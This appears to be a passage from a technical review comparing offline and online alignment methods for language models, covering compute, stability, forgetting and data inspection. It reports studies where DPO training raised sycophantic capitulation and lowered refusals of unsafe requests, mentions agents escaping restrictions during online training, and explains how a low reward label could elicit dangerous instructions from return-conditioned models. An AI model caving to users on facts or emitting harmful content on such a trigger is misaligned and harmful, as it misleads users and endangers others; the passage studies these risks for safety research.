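Even if online training usually gives a better policy, a developer may prefer to train on a fixed log because doing so needs less hardware, fails less often or carries less risk during training.

### Memory and computing time

Training a model with the usual optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights. A frozen model takes about 2 bytes per parameter. The table applies these figures to models with 8 billion parameters and leaves out working memory.

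| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory | Writes text during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, weighting, return-conditioning | Policy | None | 128 GB | No |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB | No |
| DRO | Policy, value function | Reference model | 272 GB | No |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB | Yes |
| PPO | Policy, value function | Reference model, reward model | 288 GB | Yes |

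ILQL uses three transformers and needs roughly as much memory as PPO. DPO can run in 128 GB because the logged responses never change, so a developer can compute their reference probabilities once and store them. GRPO's requirement drops to 144 GB, close to DPO's, when a program checks the answers. The larger computational burden of online training is generating the responses, one token at a time.

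Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that offline alignment needed about 9% of PPO's computing resources. This figure compares 65 GPU-hours for their score-conditioned model with 730 for PPO, each using about 100,000 examples. Weighting took 64 GPU-hours and filtering took 27.5. The offline totals include generating and scoring the logged responses, but GPU-hours don't measure the work of human annotators.

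A well-built system would probably have a lower PPO total. PPO ran on 96 GPUs, divided among four models that had to wait for one another's output. Hu and colleagues say they had not fully optimised this system and had not tried generating new text while the policy was still training on the previous batch.

Online systems have since become faster. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a fourfold speedup in reinforcement learning. The same speedup would cut PPO's 730 hours to about 183 and raise the offline share from 9% to 36%, though this is only an illustration because the algorithms and tasks differ. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generating text, or 16 for generation when they combined mathematics and chat. Generation therefore used between a fifth and a third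 of their GPUs, though this doesn't count any time the training GPUs spent waiting.

### What the log costs

Producing the log also costs money. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the 260,000 preference pairs behind the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model. For 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two, because the developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, an approach called delta learning. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from a pool generated by 23 models. The other 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

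By a rough calculation, writing a delta-learning log adds nearly 60% to the compute needed for a single training run. A model performs about 2 operations per parameter to write or read a token and about 6 to train on one. If the two responses are equally long, writing them takes about 33 billion operations per token on average, nearly all of them by the 32-billion-parameter model. One pass of DPO takes about 56 billion per token, including the operations of the reference model. The log probably adds more than 60% in GPU time, because generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than training does.

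If developers reuse the log for five runs with different settings, this cost adds only about 12% per run, whereas an online trainer has to generate new responses every time. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, ran each alignment stage several times to compare settings, and all the stages took about 9 of the 56 days needed to train their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole project cost $2.75 million, so alignment accounted for at most about $440,000.

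### Sensitivity to settings

Hu and colleagues warn that PPO is sensitive to its learning rate, batch size, KL penalty and even random seed, and that a bad combination can make the policy collapse. They say their own methods worked without careful tuning. But offline training is not always this stable. REINFORCE without correction collapses on a fixed log, and DPO's performance can peak within the first quarter of the data and then decline.

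Steadiness seems to depend more on the loss than on whether the data are fixed. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the two independently while training a small student model to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. The training text was generated by either the teacher or the student, and the loss was the forward or reverse KL divergence. With the forward KL, average accuracy on three reasoning tasks stayed between 71% and 73% for both sources of text and both learning rates. With the reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%. Filtering, weighting and return-conditioning all minimise a forward KL, which fits their reputation for stability.

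### How much earlier skill is lost

Training a model to do better at one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They tried many settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier skills. As the model improved on the new task, its earlier skills barely declined with GRPO but declined substantially with fine-tuning.

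A follow-up experiment tested whether GRPO caused less forgetting because it trained on the model's own text or because it learned to avoid bad answers. Plain likelihood training on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled throughout training, caused as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, an offline pairwise loss with no reference model, caused about as much forgetting as fine-tuning, even though it also learns from bad answers. The source of the text therefore mattered more than learning from bad answers.

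Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the model from the original. The KL divergence between the two, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well in a small image-classification experiment ($R^2 = 0.96$) and less well in language models ($R^2 = 0.71$). Online training tends to keep the model close to the original because it reweights answers the model already gives. Well-chosen fixed data can do the same. In the image experiment, where several labels counted as correct, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. Training on those fixed labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

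*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in larger models. The fixed data were correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points.

| New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
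| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on a filtered, fixed log of its own answers. In theory, this gives the always-correct policy closest to the original, so the model should forget little. In practice, it forgot much more than with GRPO for a similar gain. The theory assumes unlimited data and exact training, which the experiment lacked. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting but kept the model from reaching the same accuracy on the new task. Having the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data worked much better, with mild or no forgetting. KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

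Piskorz and colleagues dispute that the source of the training text determines how much a model forgets. In their experiments, average performance on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, whoever wrote the text. Fixed text from the teacher caused slightly less forgetting in most comparisons. But their student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities at each token, which contains much more information than a logged response and a score. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the settings of both methods they compared, so learning rate alone cannot explain their results.

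Two studies of self-distillation add further doubt. In this method, the model writes its own responses, and a copy of it that sees extra information, such as feedback, provides the target for each token. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that these targets can pull the model further from its starting point than is needed to reach the same success rate, even though the model trains on newly written text. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the average score on unrelated tests was 43.5 before training, 41.4 after fine-tuning on a fixed set of successful answers and 41.8 after GRPO. The 0.4-point gap between the last two is far smaller than the gaps in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

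Most of these studies compare online training with plain fine-tuning, so their results are more relevant to filtering and return-conditioning than to DPO. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested DPO directly on seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, using legal and medical data. Across 28 benchmarks, average performance fell by 12.7% after instruction fine-tuning and by 2.4% after DPO. Under more closely matched training conditions, DPO's loss was still only 2.7%. On the medium-sized models, GRPO's average loss was similar to DPO's. DPO's small losses seem to conflict with the poor result for SimPO, but *CapTrack* did not compare methods at an equal gain on the new task, so the DPO models may have forgotten less because they learned less.

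Particular losses may not show up in averages. After DPO on legal data, performance in other languages fell by about 9% in the worst cases, and the Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%. But applying DPO after fine-tuning restored some of what the models had lost in fine-tuning.

### Offline stages in released models

Developers usually combine offline and online training. Olmo 3's developers fine-tune the model first, then train it with DPO on a fixed log, and finish with reinforcement learning on mostly checkable rewards. The same institute trained its earlier Tülu 3 models in the same order.

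Ettinger and colleagues report that their reasoning models improved at every stage. In their ablations, reinforcement learning gave better results when it started from the DPO model than directly from the fine-tuned one, so DPO added something that the online stage alone did not. They believe that contrasting good and bad answers teaches the model more than further imitation would, and prepares it for reinforcement learning. For the chat models, they also chose pairs that encourage short answers, and the answers stayed short through the final stage.

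Not every developer gives preference pairs this role. Piskorz and colleagues point to the growing use of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one, as in Qwen3. The training text for distillation can also be fixed or newly generated, so developers face the same choice.

Neither the Olmo 3 nor the Tülu 3 training sequence includes a return-conditioned stage. PaLM 2, which was trained with control tokens, remains the clearest example of return conditioning among well-known released models.

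### Can people inspect the data first?

Developers can search a fixed log for errors, private information or dangerous instructions before training. The model also takes no actions while it trains, which matters more now that developers train agents that can use computers. During an online training run, an agent with network access might find a way past a restriction. An offline run gives it no such opportunity, although developers must still let the finished model act to test it.

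Inspecting examples catches only the problems that people can recognise in them. Blank and colleagues found a problem that they could not see in the individual examples. They asked language models factual questions and, when a model answered correctly, had the user object, for instance by telling it to admit its mistake. The fine-tuned Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. The rate rose to 32% after DPO, and the later reinforcement learning stage did not reduce it.

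This tendency to give in to the user came from the choice of models that wrote the response pairs. Under the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. No examples in the log openly taught the behaviour. Only 4% had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. In those 11, the user's request was reasonable and both responses complied with it.

The mathematics of pairwise losses suggests how such a difference can spread. Suppose that model $C$ writes every preferred response and model $R$ every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C$ and $p_R$. Given one response from each model, the chance that $C$ wrote $y_1$ is

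$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, so $r$ is the reward that best explains the labels. DPO's optimum is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The trained model moves towards everything that distinguishes $C$ from $R$, including unwanted habits. Since the log had no examples of giving in to a user, the model must also have generalised from other differences between $C$ and $R$.

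To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on pairs from different teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. The clearest evidence came from swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the original delta-learning pairs, which produced a rate of 0.6% after training instead of 35%. A person reading the responses one at a time would have had little reason to expect either result.

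Six other contrastive losses, which learn from both good and bad responses, raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. Imitating only the preferred responses had less than half the effect, as did DPO on pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from many models. Using responses from many models may therefore protect against this problem better than reading the data carefully.

Fixed data make it easier to investigate a problem after training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a fault that emerged during DPO training of Olmo 2, which began to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a distraction. Because all 378,341 preference pairs were available, researchers could look for those responsible, remove them and train again, though each test required a full new DPO run. This approach worked poorly for the behaviour that Blank and colleagues studied, where removing up to 60,000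 suspect pairs had only a weak effect, probably because nearly every pair contributed a little.

### Mistakes that stay in place

Offline training gives the model no feedback on its new responses. If training makes a bad habit more likely, the logged data may contain nothing to discourage it, as when DPO made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Piskorz and colleagues also found that training on the student's own text helped it solve harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, with either form of KL divergence. That advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

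Wrong labels are a separate problem, which sampling new responses does not necessarily solve. If annotators prefer confident but wrong answers, a reward model trained on their labels will probably score such answers highly, and an online policy can then learn to write new kinds of them. Correcting this requires new judgements or a program that checks answers reliably. But rewards from a program help only with the behaviour it checks. Olmo 3's final training stage did not change the model's tendency to give in to users, and rewarding correct first answers does not directly train a model to defend them when a user objects.

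### Low-reward behaviour on request

Return-conditioning has a safety problem that filtering avoids. Since the model learns to imitate bad responses as well as good ones, a user who can set the target reward may be able to ask for the bad ones.

Suppose the reference model generated the logged responses and 1% of them contain dangerous instructions. If a reward model places all of these in the lowest-scoring tenth, then by Bayes' rule a model trained on the log would write dangerous instructions 10% of the time when asked for that tenth. If the label identifies dangerous responses exactly, the share rises to 100% when the model is asked for that label. Filtering would have removed these responses from the training data, although the model might still have learned the same facts in pre-training.

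Experiments confirm that low targets can change behaviour substantially. Luo and colleagues' comment-trained model gave mostly wrong answers when asked for incoherent ones, and Hu and colleagues' score-conditioned model went off topic when given a very low score. But these tests measured wrong or irrelevant answers, not dangerous ones. A more direct test would give a return-conditioned model harmful requests with its lowest label, and compare its compliance rate with that of a filtered model trained on the same log.

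The same property lets users control qualities such as tone and helpfulness, as in SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context. A company could use one model for both formal answers to its legal department and friendlier ones to customers. A policy trained by filtering or DPO has one built-in balance between such qualities, which users can change only through ordinary instructions.

The danger depends on who controls the label. A company that runs the model on its own servers can set the label itself and remove any labels that users type. Hu and colleagues wrote their scores as ordinary text in the prompt, so a user could try to add another score if the company didn't filter it out. If the company releases the model's weights, anyone can write the whole prompt, including the label. It would then be safer to delete dangerous responses from the log before training, and use low labels only for faults such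 as rambling or a dull style.
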